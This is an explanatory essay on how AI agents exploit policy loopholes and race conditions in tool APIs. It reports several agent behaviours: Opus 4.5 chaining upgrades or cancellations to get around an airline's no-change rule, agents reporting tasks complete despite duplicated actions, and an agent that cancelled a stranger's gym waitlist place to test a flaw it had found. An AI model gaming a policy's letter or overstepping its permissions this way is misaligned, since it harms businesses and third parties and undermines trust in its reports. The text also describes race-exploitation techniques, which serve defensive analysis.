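As with cancellations, the server relies on the agent to enforce the rule on changing flights. It would have let Opus 4.5 change the flights on a basic economy ticket directly. Opus 4.5 took a longer route because it was trying to obey the written policy. In effect, it checked each call against the policy's wording, but the wording allowed something the airline presumably didn't want.

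### Two ways around one rule

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers the testing of Opus 4.5, describes both routes. In one, the model cancelled a customer's reservation and made a new one for the dates they wanted. It reasoned that the policy restricted modifications, and that cancelling and rebooking was not a modification.

The other route starts with an upgrade. Suppose that a basic economy seat costs $100 and an economy seat $150, on both Friday and Sunday, and that a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move from Friday to Sunday. (The prices are invented.)

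| Step | What the policy permits | Ticket afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Basic economy, Friday | $100 |
| Upgrade the cabin | Any reservation may change cabin | Economy, Friday | $150 |
| Change the flights | Economy customers may change flights | Economy, Sunday | $150 |
| Downgrade the cabin (optional) | Any reservation may change cabin | Basic economy, Sunday | $100 |

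With the downgrade, the customer has moved a basic economy ticket from Friday to Sunday for free, although the policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights.

A similar workaround could cost the airline even more. If a business-class seat costs $400, a customer could upgrade from basic economy for $300, cancel, and presumably get the whole $400 back, including the fare for the original nonrefundable ticket. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the policy clause by clause and found it unclear whether "business flight" means a flight originally booked in business class or one that is in business class now. Cao lists this gap as untested.

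### What the model was thinking

Anthropic published some of the reasoning that Opus 4.5 wrote out before acting. In one run, it wrote "Wait—this could be a solution!", listed the upgrade and the flight change, and concluded, "This would be within policy!"

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model's launch post, includes a longer passage. The model first notes that basic economy customers can't change their flights, so it clearly hadn't overlooked the prohibition. It then quotes the rule on changing cabins and notes that this doesn't quite help, because the customer wants different flights. Finally, it splits the request into an upgrade and a flight change, and finds a rule that allows each.

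Anthropic thought empathy drove the behaviour. When a simulated customer needed to move their flights after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". In several versions that Anthropic tested, the model looked for ways around the policy without being told to.

The evidence for this motive is fairly weak, however. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. In a maths problem in the same system card, the model's working led to one result, but it wrote down a different, correct answer. In Anthropic's main example of the upgrade route, the benefit to the customer was an earlier or nonstop flight, which a customer could want without being in distress. A general tendency to find a way to do what the customer asks would explain both cases.

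Models from other companies found the same workarounds. Cao ran OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of the airline's 50 tasks. In one task, a customer wants to replace a connecting flight with a nonstop one on the same day and is willing to pay for economy. All three models identified an upgrade as a possible way to allow the change. GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 accepted it as valid. Kimi-K2-Thinking rejected it on the grounds that a ticket booked as basic economy stays unchangeable after an upgrade, though in one run it upgraded the cabin and changed the flights anyway.

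The same model also behaved differently from one run to the next. In a task about a family emergency, where the expected answer was to refuse, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each tried the upgrade route in one run out of four. All of these models date from 2025, so the newest models may do this more or less often.

### What the scores measure

Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, sent the corrections to the benchmark's maintainers, and published scores on both versions.

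| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 points |

A footnote in the system card gives a slightly different score for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, 67.9%, and doesn't explain the difference.

The 17.7 points can't be attributed entirely to Opus 4.5's use of loopholes, because Anthropic also corrected other faults in how the tasks were set up and graded. Opus 4.1 gained almost 15 points, although Anthropic reports the loopholes only for Opus 4.5. In Cao's audit, the two routes affected four of the 50 tasks. Each task is worth two percentage points, so the routes could account for at most 8 of the 17.7 points if Cao found every affected task.

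Other faults were common. Princeton HAL, a project that compares AI agents, reports on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench have known problems. Some of the answer keys it rejected required the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the customer had no right to cancel.

The benchmark graded the upgrade route inconsistently. Anthropic wrote that the grading expected agents to refuse modification requests, and in the family emergency task it did. But in the nonstop task, Cao found that the expected answer was to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights, in two separate calls. Each of the three models made both changes in a single call in one of its runs, and those runs scored zero even though the customer ended up with the right cabin and flights.

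Anthropic advises against using these airline tasks to compare models or to measure how reliably models follow a policy, so the scores can't establish whether Opus 4.5 did anything wrong.

### If each step is allowed, is the whole route?

The argument in the model's defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The policy permits each step.
2. If a policy permits each of several steps, it permits taking them one after another.
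3. Therefore, the policy permits the route.

Anthropic's launch post takes roughly this view. It calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and attributes the failing score to the benchmark, which hadn't anticipated that route. The system card is more critical, describing the model as exploiting loopholes against the apparent intent of the policies and identifying a gap between the letter and the spirit of the model's instructions.

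The two documents differ partly because they don't cover quite the same behaviour. The launch post describes only a customer who pays for an upgrade and then changes flights, while the system card also covers cancelling and rebooking, as well as the optional downgrade. The launch post does say, however, that in other contexts, clever ways around a restriction could count as *reward hacking*, which is closely related to specification gaming.

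For the upgrade route, the first premise is fairly strong. Cao points out that "without changing the flights" could mean either that customers may change cabin only if they keep their flights, or merely that they don't have to change flights to change cabin. The upgrade satisfies both readings because the flights stay the same during that step. Once the ticket is in economy, the rule for economy tickets seems to apply. The main doubt is whether "basic economy" describes the ticket's current cabin or how the customer originally bought it, and the policy leaves this unclear.

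The second premise is weaker. The lamp cycle is a counterexample, since the owner was happy for customers to order, cancel and redeem credit, but not to do all three with the same $10. However, we can't reject the premise entirely. A customer who may buy a ticket and may add a bag expects to be able to do both. If a business could forbid any combination after the fact, nobody could rely on its rules.

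Courts have struggled with this problem in tax cases for about a century. Under the *step transaction doctrine*, US courts may treat formally separate steps as a single transaction if they were parts of one plan.

*Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case, is an early example of the thinking behind the doctrine. Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, it transferred the shares to a new company, which passed them on to her and dissolved, all within about a week. The steps matched the wording of a tax rule for company reorganisations. The Court still ruled against Gregory because the new company had no business purpose and existed only to get the shares to her. But it also accepted that people may plan to reduce their taxes by lawful means.

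Courts have developed three tests for deciding whether to combine steps:

- Binding commitment: when the person took the first step, had they already committed themselves to the later ones?
- End result: did they plan the steps from the start as a way to reach one result?
- Interdependence: would the earlier steps have been pointless without the later ones?

After upgrading, a customer can still decide to keep their flights, so the upgrade route fails the binding commitment test. It passes the end result test because the model planned both steps before making the first call. The result of the interdependence test depends on whether the customer would want the upgrade for its own sake.

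Another of Cao's tasks provides a clearer case of interdependence. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one run, GPT-5 treated a change as a requirement for a certificate, changed the customer's flights, and then issued a $150 certificate.

The tax doctrine shows that a workable set of rules can permit individual steps without automatically permitting every combination, though it doesn't govern airlines and its three tests can disagree. Considering the steps together doesn't prove that the result is forbidden. The question becomes whether a basic economy customer may pay to travel on a different flight. That is harder to answer than whether customers may upgrade or whether economy customers may change flights, and the answer depends on the rule's purpose.

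### Three customers who want to change flights

Basic economy customers can't change their flights, and the policy doesn't give a reason. The airline most likely wants to sell cheap seats to people who accept fixed plans and charge more to people who want flexibility.

Suppose first that the customer pays $50 for the upgrade, moves to Sunday and flies in economy. The airline receives the full economy fare, but it still loses something because customers can wait to pay for flexibility until they need it. A customer with a 10% chance of needing a change could buy basic economy and upgrade only if necessary, paying $100 + 0.1 × $50 = $105 on average. The airline presumably intended them to pay $150 from the start for the same flexibility.

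Some real airlines seem willing to accept that. The Points Guy, a travel website, describes an offer from United to switch from basic economy to economy for $45, $5 more than the original difference in fares, and suggests that customers might buy the upgrade only if their plans change. In *Upgrading from Economy Basic to Economy Standard*, a post on a travel forum, an Air Canada customer recalls a phone agent explaining the same two steps. The upgrade would cost about $50 per flight in each direction, plus a change fee and any difference in fare. If this one customer's account is accurate, a human agent openly recommended the same route as Opus 4.5.

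American Airlines has been more restrictive. According to Travel Weekly's *American Airlines makes basic economy buyout easier for agents*, travel agencies can pay to move a customer out of basic economy only if the dates, times and destinations stay exactly the same. Like the simulated airline's rule on cabins, this could be a condition on the upgrade alone or a limit on later changes too. So an upgrade that the customer pays for and keeps is defensible, but whether it is permitted depends on the airline.

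Changing the flight this way is much harder to defend if the customer downgrades again after moving to Sunday. The upgrade then exists only to make the ticket changeable, like the company that existed only to pass shares to Gregory. The customer gets the $50 back, so the airline isn't paid for the flexibility. If every agent did this, the ban on changing basic economy flights would only add two calls to each change. Anthropic mentions the downgrade as an option but doesn't report how often Opus 4.5 used it.

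The third customer booked less than 24 hours ago. In the main example from the original τ-bench paper, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and their instructions are to ask for a cancellation and a new booking if a change isn't possible. They booked a basic economy ticket 21 hours earlier. The agent explains that it can't change the ticket but offers to cancel it and book another, which Yao and colleagues present as the right response. (The customer then decides just to cancel.)

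This doesn't defeat the purpose of the no-change rule, because the policy gives all customers a day to cancel for any reason. US regulations also let travellers cancel within 24 hours without a penalty, according to NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*.

After 24 hours, the same two calls may be plain disobedience rather than clever use of a gap, because the cancellation itself seems to break a written rule unless another ground for cancelling applies. Cao found a reading that might still allow it. The policy describes travel insurance as a way to get a refund, so the listed grounds might restrict refunds rather than cancellations. A customer could then always cancel by giving up the fare. But they would also have to pay for the new ticket in full, so the airline would have little need for protection.

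### Does it matter whom the agent serves?

Whether a sequence of calls breaks the airline's policy doesn't depend on who makes them. But it does matter when we judge the agent.

A human airline employee in Opus 4.5's position who noticed the upgrade route could ask a manager whether it was acceptable, or remember what happened the last time somebody tried it. Cao notes that LLM agents lack this kind of context and supervision. The simulated airline's agent is allowed to transfer a customer to a human only when it can't handle the request itself, and an agent that has found an apparently permitted route may conclude that it can handle the request.

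If the agent refuses a route that the airline would allow, the customer misses their new flight and the airline loses a $50 sale. Using a route that the airline would forbid could do much more damage, because the same model may be serving thousands of customers. A generous employee makes a few exceptions, but a model used for every chat can in effect rewrite the fare rules. A service agent therefore has good reason to give more weight to a rule's likely purpose, at least until the airline has made a decision. It could also tell the customer that it isn't sure, which would be more honest than presenting the route as settled policy.

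A customer's agent has no similar duty to protect the airline's pricing. Its user would probably want it to find the upgrade route, as they would expect a good travel agent to. Some legal systems interpret unclear terms in consumer contracts in the customer's favour, although a service agent's instructions may not be part of the contract.

The customer's agent still shouldn't lie. In another of Cao's tasks, the simulated customer falsely claimed to be a gold member, and Mistral's model accepted the claim and offered compensation in two of four runs. A personal agent that made the same claim would be deceiving the airline.

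So the same upgrade can be reasonable for a customer's agent to request but questionable for the airline's agent to suggest. Reversing the upgrade afterward is worse in both cases, but a customer's agent would at least be acting for the person who benefits.

### Writing the purpose into the rule

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when the policy specified that the aim was to prevent any path to modification, rather than only direct modification. Anthropic doesn't give the exact wording or the number of runs, so we can't tell how reliable the fix is. But the result suggests that the model was trying to follow its instructions and not just looking for an excuse to break them.

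The revised policy restricts an outcome instead of a method. An airline might write, "A customer who bought a basic economy ticket may not move to different flights by any combination of steps." This forbids the upgrade route even if the person writing it never thought of that route. However, broad rules about outcomes can easily block things that a business is happy to allow. This one would also forbid cancelling and rebooking within 24 hours, so the airline would have to add an exception.

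Cao recommends narrower wording that tells the agent not to propose an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This would be easy to follow and would match the answers the benchmark's maintainers now expect, but the outcome would depend on what the customer already knows. Personal agents would soon learn to ask for the upgrade, so the restriction would mostly affect customers without a personal agent.

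Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, has since released τ³-bench, with corrections that drew on work by Amazon and Anthropic. Cao compared the airline files from June 2025 and March 2026 and found that the maintainers had revised 29 of the 50 tasks but left the policy's text unchanged. The customer in the nonstop task now explicitly asks for an upgrade followed by a separate flight change. The customer in the family emergency task now refuses any upgrade.

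Cao considers these opposite answers to the same question. That seems a little strong, because a customer who refuses to upgrade gives the agent no chance to use the route. Only the nonstop task addresses whether the route is allowed, and it permits the upgrade. The maintainers also revised another task so that cancelling and rebooking is the expected answer. Anyone who writes a new task with a willing customer will still have to guess what the policy means. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (October 2026) still includes both the ban on changing basic economy flights and the permission to change cabin.

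A server can make an ambiguous rule harmless, even if the wording stays the same. Cao also found two unclear rules in the benchmark's online shop, one of which leaves open whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying its items. None of the 1,368 runs exploited either gap, because modifying or exchanging an order's items changes its status, which blocks further changes. A flight reservation keeps the same status after an upgrade, so the next call goes through. Cao cautions that the airline's policy is also more complicated than the shop's, and that two examples aren't enough to separate the effect of complicated rules from that of weak checks.

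## Race conditions between calls

The invented shop has so far handled one request at a time, but real servers handle many at once, so the result of a check can be out of date by the time the server acts on it. For example, the status field that prevents a second exchange in the τ-bench shop works only if the first request changes the status before the second one reads it.

### Two cancellations of one order

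Suppose a customer has paid $100 for order 1001, and two `cancel_order` requests for it arrive at almost the same moment. The server handles each request in two steps. It first reads the order's status and continues only if the status is "paid". It then changes the status to "cancelled" and refunds $100.

Call the requests A and B. Each has to read before it writes, which leaves six possible orders for the four steps.

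| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads "paid" | A writes | B reads "cancelled" | B stops | $100 |
| A reads "paid" | B reads "paid" | A writes | B writes | $200 |
| A reads "paid" | B reads "paid" | B writes | A writes | $200 |
| B reads "paid" | A reads "paid" | A writes | B writes | $200 |
| B reads "paid" | A reads "paid" | B writes | A writes | $200 |
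| B reads "paid" | B writes | A reads "cancelled" | A stops | $100 |

In four of the six possible orderings, both requests read "paid" before either one writes, and the shop refunds $200 for a $100 order. The order's final status is "cancelled" in all six, so the order record alone wouldn't reveal the double refund.

With more requests, a larger share of the possible orderings leads the shop to pay more than once. The shop pays only once if the request that reads first writes in the next step. With *n* requests, 2*n* − 1 steps remain after the first read, and that write could be any of them, so only 1/(2*n* − 1) of the possible orderings are safe. That is a third for two requests and a fifth for three.

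These fractions aren't probabilities, because the risk depends on timing. If the read and the write are 50 milliseconds apart, two requests that arrive at random moments within the same ten seconds will overlap about 1% of the time. If a program sends both at once, they may overlap on most attempts.

This is a *race condition*, a fault in which the outcome depends on how the steps of overlapping requests interleave. In the lamp cycle, the order of the calls matters, but the customer can take a week to make them. Here, the two calls cost the shop nothing extra in either order if one finishes before the other starts. The earlier definition of a loophole applies only to calls that run one at a time. To cover race conditions, a call must also count as passing its check if the server accepted it based on an out-of-date state.

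A group of steps has *atomicity* if either all of them take effect or none do. The write step needs this because if the server crashed after changing the status but before paying, the customer would have a cancelled order and no refund. But atomic writes don't prevent the double refund, since both writes can complete in full.

The shop also needs *isolation*, which means overlapping requests have the same result as if they had run one at a time. Only the first and last rows of the table meet that standard.

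This fault is also called, more specifically, *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU). The server checks the status, another request changes it, and the server then uses the outdated answer. Programmers often say that a check and its use should be "atomic", which loosely means that nothing can come between them.

### How an agent causes a race by accident

An agent can send overlapping requests without planning to, most simply by making several tool calls at once. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude may by default request several tools in one response, and the programmer decides whether to run them together or in sequence. Reading two order records at once is usually safe. But suppose a customer with $50 of credit asks for two $50 items, and the agent requests `redeem_credit` for both in the same response. If the program runs the calls together, each call may read a balance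 of $50 and succeed.

Retries are a second cause. If a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the server never received it, has already carried it out, or is still working on it. If the server is still working on it, a second `cancel_order` call can overlap with the first and refund the order twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents handle this uncertainty. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made requests fail in controlled ways. The instructions told the agents to perform each action exactly once. The results for six leading models depended heavily on the type of failure:

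- When the server had carried out the action but its reply was lost, agents duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked the records first and found that it had gone through.
- When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing, and tried again before the first request took effect.
- When the network delivered the same request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. The agent saw only a success message and had no reason to suspect a problem.

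Better reasoning can't fully solve the second case. Li proved that an agent can't distinguish a request that will never run from a slow one until the slow one takes effect. An agent that eventually retries a request that will never run will therefore also retry a slow one if the delay is long enough. Waiting longer before checking reduces the risk of duplication, but removes it only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When Li let the delay vary between 40 seconds and two hours, agents duplicated the action in 64% of runs with no added wait, 33% with a five-minute wait and 16% with an hour's wait.

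Li's experiment didn't measure double refunds, because repeating a refund had no effect in the simulated billing service. Many of the duplicates it measured, such as a second charge, would hurt the customer more than the business. The agents rarely noticed the duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate under the standard setup, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Races can also involve several agents on one account. Two family members might each tell an assistant to spend the same $50 of credit. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a hypothetical booking agent that reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds composing its request. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the old date.

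Most of the evidence for this kind of race comes from memory that agents share, rather than from records like a shop's. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a small test in which four agents wrote to the same entry at once. In all 20 trials, some of their work silently disappeared. Khan also reproduced a fault of this kind in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

### Using a race on purpose

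A customer or an agent might instead send two cancellations at once, expecting both to succeed. People have exploited races like this. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, moving coins out of an account before the exchange updated the account's balance. The attacker repeated this through other accounts and then withdrew the coins. Flexcoin lost all the Bitcoin it stored and shut down.

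*RACEDB* (Chen, Kwon and Lee) lists later cases, including double use of a coupon at Instacart and duplicate balance transfers at Starbucks. It also describes a technique that packs several requests into a single network packet so that they arrive together. An agent that can write and run code could presumably use this technique without relying on its tool calls to overlap.

The agent experiments above are good evidence for accidental races, but they don't show whether an agent would cause one deliberately. Li asked agents to avoid duplicates, so a duplicate was a failure, and Khan studied faults that nobody had tried to cause.

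An impatient retry and a deliberate double cancellation can produce the same pair of requests, so they may be hard for a server to distinguish. Chen and colleagues say a shop also has to plan for ordinary users who trigger a race by accident. Repeated double cancellations are probably a better clue, because an honest agent has little reason to cancel every order twice.

### Races in shop software before agents

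*ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017), the best-known study of race conditions in online shops, predates LLM agents by several years. It tested 12 popular e-commerce programs, written in four programming languages and used by about two million websites.

They looked for possible races in records of normal use, so they didn't have to catch one as it happened. They filled a cart and checked out at each shop, recording every database operation that resulted. Their software grouped these operations by request, built a graph of which operations could affect one another, and searched it for loops. In the refund example, A's read could come before B's write, and B's write before A's write, so a path leaves request A, passes through B and returns to A. Such a loop means that the requests may produce a result they couldn't produce if they ran one at a time, in any order.

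This produced far too many warnings, with a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per shop program. Most were irrelevant to anything a shop would care about, so the researchers chose three rules and kept only the warnings that involved the relevant data:

- Stock never goes below zero and matches the orders placed.
- Nobody uses a gift voucher beyond its limit.
- The customer pays for everything in the order.

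That reduced the median to 37. The researchers then attacked their own copies of the software to see which warnings were real.

"ACIDRain" reports 22 vulnerabilities in 11 of the 12 online-shop programs it covers: nine affecting stock, eight affecting vouchers and five affecting the cart. In three programs, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by sending several checkout requests at the same time. In others, a customer could start paying for a pen and add a laptop to the cart during checkout. The shop then charged for the pen but created an order for both items. Wang and colleagues had found a similar flaw in Interspire.

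These results show that the standard software was vulnerable, though individual shops might have fixed it. Some races were also hard to trigger, so in eight of the 22 cases the researchers added a 200-millisecond delay between the shop program and its database, which widened the gap between check and use.

Some developers confirmed the flaws and proposed fixes, but OpenCart's developer told the researchers to "use your brain!" and closed two of the reports. Broadleaf's developers preferred to let customers use a voucher in several checkouts at once, because refusing the voucher would annoy them. If that is the business's policy, overusing a voucher isn't a loophole there, but Warszawski and Bailis doubted that the developers had considered deliberate abuse.

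Chen and colleagues later examined 14 web applications and found 39 races, 18 of them new. In one shop program, the server counted a coupon's previous uses but recorded the new use only later in the checkout, so two accounts checking out at the same time could both use a single-use coupon.

### When the agent has the out-of-date information

In the double refund, the server acts on an outdated status. An agent can make the same mistake because it reads data with one call, takes several seconds to decide what to do, and then makes another call. Two studies examine this version of the problem, which usually harms the agent's own user.

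Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, created TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. They looked for tasks in which the agent reads something and later acts as if it hadn't changed, and found 56. Using GPT-4o, they tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
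- Watching for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and only 14% of those in the agent's plans.
- Combining two calls into one tool reduced the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. If these are percentages of the 66 tasks, the number fell from about eight to five, too small a difference to put much weight on. The figures also count sequences that a badly timed change could spoil, not successful attacks. The clearest result is the shorter gap, though a change can still happen during it.

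*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites where something changed after the agent looked but before it acted. In one case, an agent was told to buy a ticket for at most $600. It saw a price of $500, the price rose to $700 while it was deciding, and it bought the ticket anyway.

All ten agents failed when prices or other data changed, and when a login code or similar item expired. Three coped with layout changes because they selected a specific button instead of clicking at a position on the screen, but that didn't help when the price next to the button had changed.

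The researchers then made one agent check for page changes immediately before each action and stop if it found any. Over ten runs per case, this reduced the share of cases with a failure from 100% to 0%. A warning in the agent's prompt made no difference. The check still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, down from around ten seconds when the agent planned without it. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also make the agent stop unnecessarily.

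The remaining gap exists because an agent can't tell a browser to "click this only if the price is still $500". A business that designs an API can support this kind of condition. For example, a `buy_ticket` call could include a maximum price, and the server could refuse the purchase if the current price is higher.

### What the server can do

The same idea fixes the double refund. With a *conditional update*, the shop's server uses a single instruction to tell the database to change order 1001 to "cancelled" if it is still "paid". The database lets only one request at a time change the record and reports whether anything changed. The server pays the refund only if the order changed, so the second request gets no refund.

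A conditional update protects only the operations that use it. If the shop also has a `return_order` call that pays refunds after checking a different field, a cancellation and a return could still overlap. The check and the write also have to happen as one atomic step. Magento, one of the programs that Warszawski and Bailis tested, locked the stock record before changing it but checked the stock level before taking the lock, so the race remained.

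The shop could instead allow only one refund record per order. The database would reject a second refund record for order 1001, whether it came from a cancellation or a return. This works as long as the server creates the record before it sends any money. But a customer who buys a lamp and a chair may return them on different days and be owed a refund for each. The shop would then need one record per item, or a rule that total refunds never exceed the payment.

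A more general remedy is a *serializable transaction*. A transaction is a group of database operations that a programmer marks as a unit. If transactions are serializable, the database guarantees that their combined result is the same as if they had run one at a time in some order. With the two cancellations, the database might make one wait or start again, and that one would then read "cancelled".

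A database's strongest isolation setting prevents these races only if the programmer puts the check and the write in the same transaction. Of the 22 vulnerabilities reported in *ACIDRain*, 17 would have remained even under that setting because the programmers hadn't grouped the operations into transactions correctly. The other five came from the weaker settings that databases used by default.

A transaction also can't easily cover an agent's whole task. If the database locked the ticket price while the agent spent ten seconds generating its next step, other customers might have to wait. If it let everyone continue and rejected outdated work at the end, the agent might have to repeat a long task. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that the standard methods suit transactions that finish quickly, while agents may run for hours or days.

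*Idempotency keys* prevent a retry from repeating an action. The agent, or the program running it, attaches a unique label to each request and reuses that label if it retries. If the server has already handled a request with that label, it returns the original result. In the system that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, the server stores keys for 24 hours by default.

When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. When agents retried with the original key while the first request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries created a duplicate. The failures came from agents that sent the first request without a key or invented a new key for the retry.

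Models can also mix up keys. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a second, invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time, but it seems safer to let ordinary code manage the keys.

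Code that detects repeated requests needs a rule for which requests count as the same. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing a key for each request from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time. A retry in the next block would get a new key, so the server wouldn't recognize it as a repeat. Two agents cancelling the same order would also have different keys. And if a customer really wanted two identical lamps, the server might treat the second order as a repeat.

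Keys also work only if the client cooperates. Someone who wants two refunds can send two cancellations with different keys. So even if every honest agent uses keys correctly, the shop still needs a conditional update or a limit on refund records.

All four remedies would leave the lamp cycle untouched, because its calls already satisfy what each remedy requires.

| Remedy | What it requires | What happens in the lamp cycle |
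|---|---|---|
| Conditional update | The order is still "paid" when the server cancels it | All five orders are |
| One refund record per order | The order has no earlier refund | Each order gets one refund |
| Serializable transactions | The result matches some one-at-a-time order | The calls already run one at a time |
| Idempotency keys | A repeated request has no further effect | Every order and cancellation is a new request with its own key |

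Warszawski and Bailis explain that serializable transactions preserve a business rule under overlapping requests if the code already preserves it when requests run one at a time. The lamp shop's code breaks its rule even when requests run one at a time, so the customer would get the same free $50 even if the database had perfect isolation.

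## How agents come upon these sequences

An agent can work out the lamp loophole and exploit it during an ordinary task, because getting around obstacles is a large part of what people use agents for.

### From a refusal to another route

Suppose a customer of the invented shop has no store credit and tells a personal assistant, "Get me that $10 light bulb with store credit." The assistant calls `redeem_credit`, and the server refuses because the balance is $0. The call can't pass until the balance rises, so the assistant rereads the tool descriptions. According to them, `create_order` earns $10 of credit on orders of $100 or more, and `cancel_order` gives a full refund before shipping. From these two descriptions, the assistant can plan to order a lamp, cancel the order and redeem the credit.

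That plan is one of the two three-call sequences that break the shop's rule. A blind search might have to try most of the 27 possible sequences to find it, but the assistant reasoned backwards from what the refused call needed.

Many refusals call for this persistence, and an agent that gave up at every error would be of little use. If a server rejects an order because the address has no postcode, a good assistant looks up the postcode and tries again. "Insufficient credit" looks like the same kind of message, and it doesn't indicate whether the business cares how the customer gets the credit.

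The agent is looking for a trace in which *g*, as defined earlier, equals 1 at every step and the customer gets what they wanted. The server's replies reveal a lot about *g* but very little about *P*, the set of traces the business permits. This usually does no harm, because the easiest trace is the one the business planned. Once the server has refused that one, the remaining traces are more likely to be ones that nobody planned.

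Sometimes the agent can't tell from the descriptions whether a route will work, so it tries the route. Trying to read a record changes nothing, but unless the API has a dry-run mode, the only sure way to find out whether the server will accept a cancellation is to cancel something. An agent at an Australian gym reportedly tested this by cancelling another customer's place in a queue.

### The gym case

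Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, was tired of competing for places in popular gym classes, so he gave the job of booking them to OpenClaw, an agent program that connects a language model to websites, calendars, email and other services. His copy used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the incident to 30 April. Australia's ABC News reported it on 10 August, using chat logs and screenshots from Bird, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026).

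The agent first found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym's system was supposed to allow. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Bruce Schneier, 2026) reports that Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, then asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the API had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations. It added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and said that Bird had moved from fourth to third.

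Bird asked the agent to put the other person back on the list. "Bad news – I can't add them back," it answered, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The agent went through the API's calls and their authorisation rules to explain why. Apparently the server would let one member remove another, but not add them.

Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent answered by doing part of it. A person at the front desk might have said, "I could, but I'd have to take somebody else off the list." The agent could have given a similar answer after reading the API's description, with a warning that it hadn't confirmed the flaw. Instead, it tested the flaw on a stranger's place on the list, which made the answer more certain but harmed the stranger.

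The accounts disagree on some details. Schneier's account describes bookings several weeks ahead, while Bird, in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, writes of months. The Hacker News emphasises that nobody asked the agent to test a cancellation. This is consistent with Bird's question about the waitlist, since asking to move up is not the same as asking for someone to be removed.

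The story also calls for some caution, since it depends on Bird's own records. Information Age reports that many readers were sceptical because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. Bird's post says the agent could remove other members from the waitlist but doesn't mention that it removed one. The post adds that the agent later wrote an email reporting the flaws to the software provider and suggesting fixes, but only after Bird told it to.

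### Two different flaws

The gym's software had two flaws, which are easy to run together because the same agent found both.

Only the website enforced the booking window. It didn't offer later dates, but the server accepted them, just as the API accepted any number of lamps even though the quantity menu stopped at two. The agent made an otherwise normal booking for its own user, but for a date outside the window.

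The waitlist flaw was that the server didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) identifies this as Broken Object Level Authorization, which OWASP ranked first among API security risks in 2023. The same kind of fault let a Graylog user create a token for an administrator.

The missing ownership check is not a loophole in the strict sense, because cancelling a stranger's reservation is wrong whatever calls came before it. Booking beyond the window is also wrong by itself, if the gym really has that rule. So the case is weak evidence about combinations of calls. It is more useful as an example of how an agent gets from a harmless request to a call the business never meant to accept. The same process could lead an agent to a combination of valid calls that breaks a policy.

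Bird's post also mentions that the agent compared the faulty calls with others in the same API that checked authorisation properly. The provider evidently knew how to write such a check but had left it out in some places, just as the bulletin board screened new posts but not edits.

### Was it specification gaming?

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, responded the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) linked the incident to specification gaming, because removing the other customer fulfilled Bird's request in a way Bird hadn't intended or explicitly approved.

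This fits the waitlist well, since Bird wanted a better position but was alarmed by how the agent got it. It fits the early bookings much less well, because someone who wants regular places in popular classes might be delighted to have them months ahead. In that case, the agent did what the user intended, and only the gym had a reason to object.

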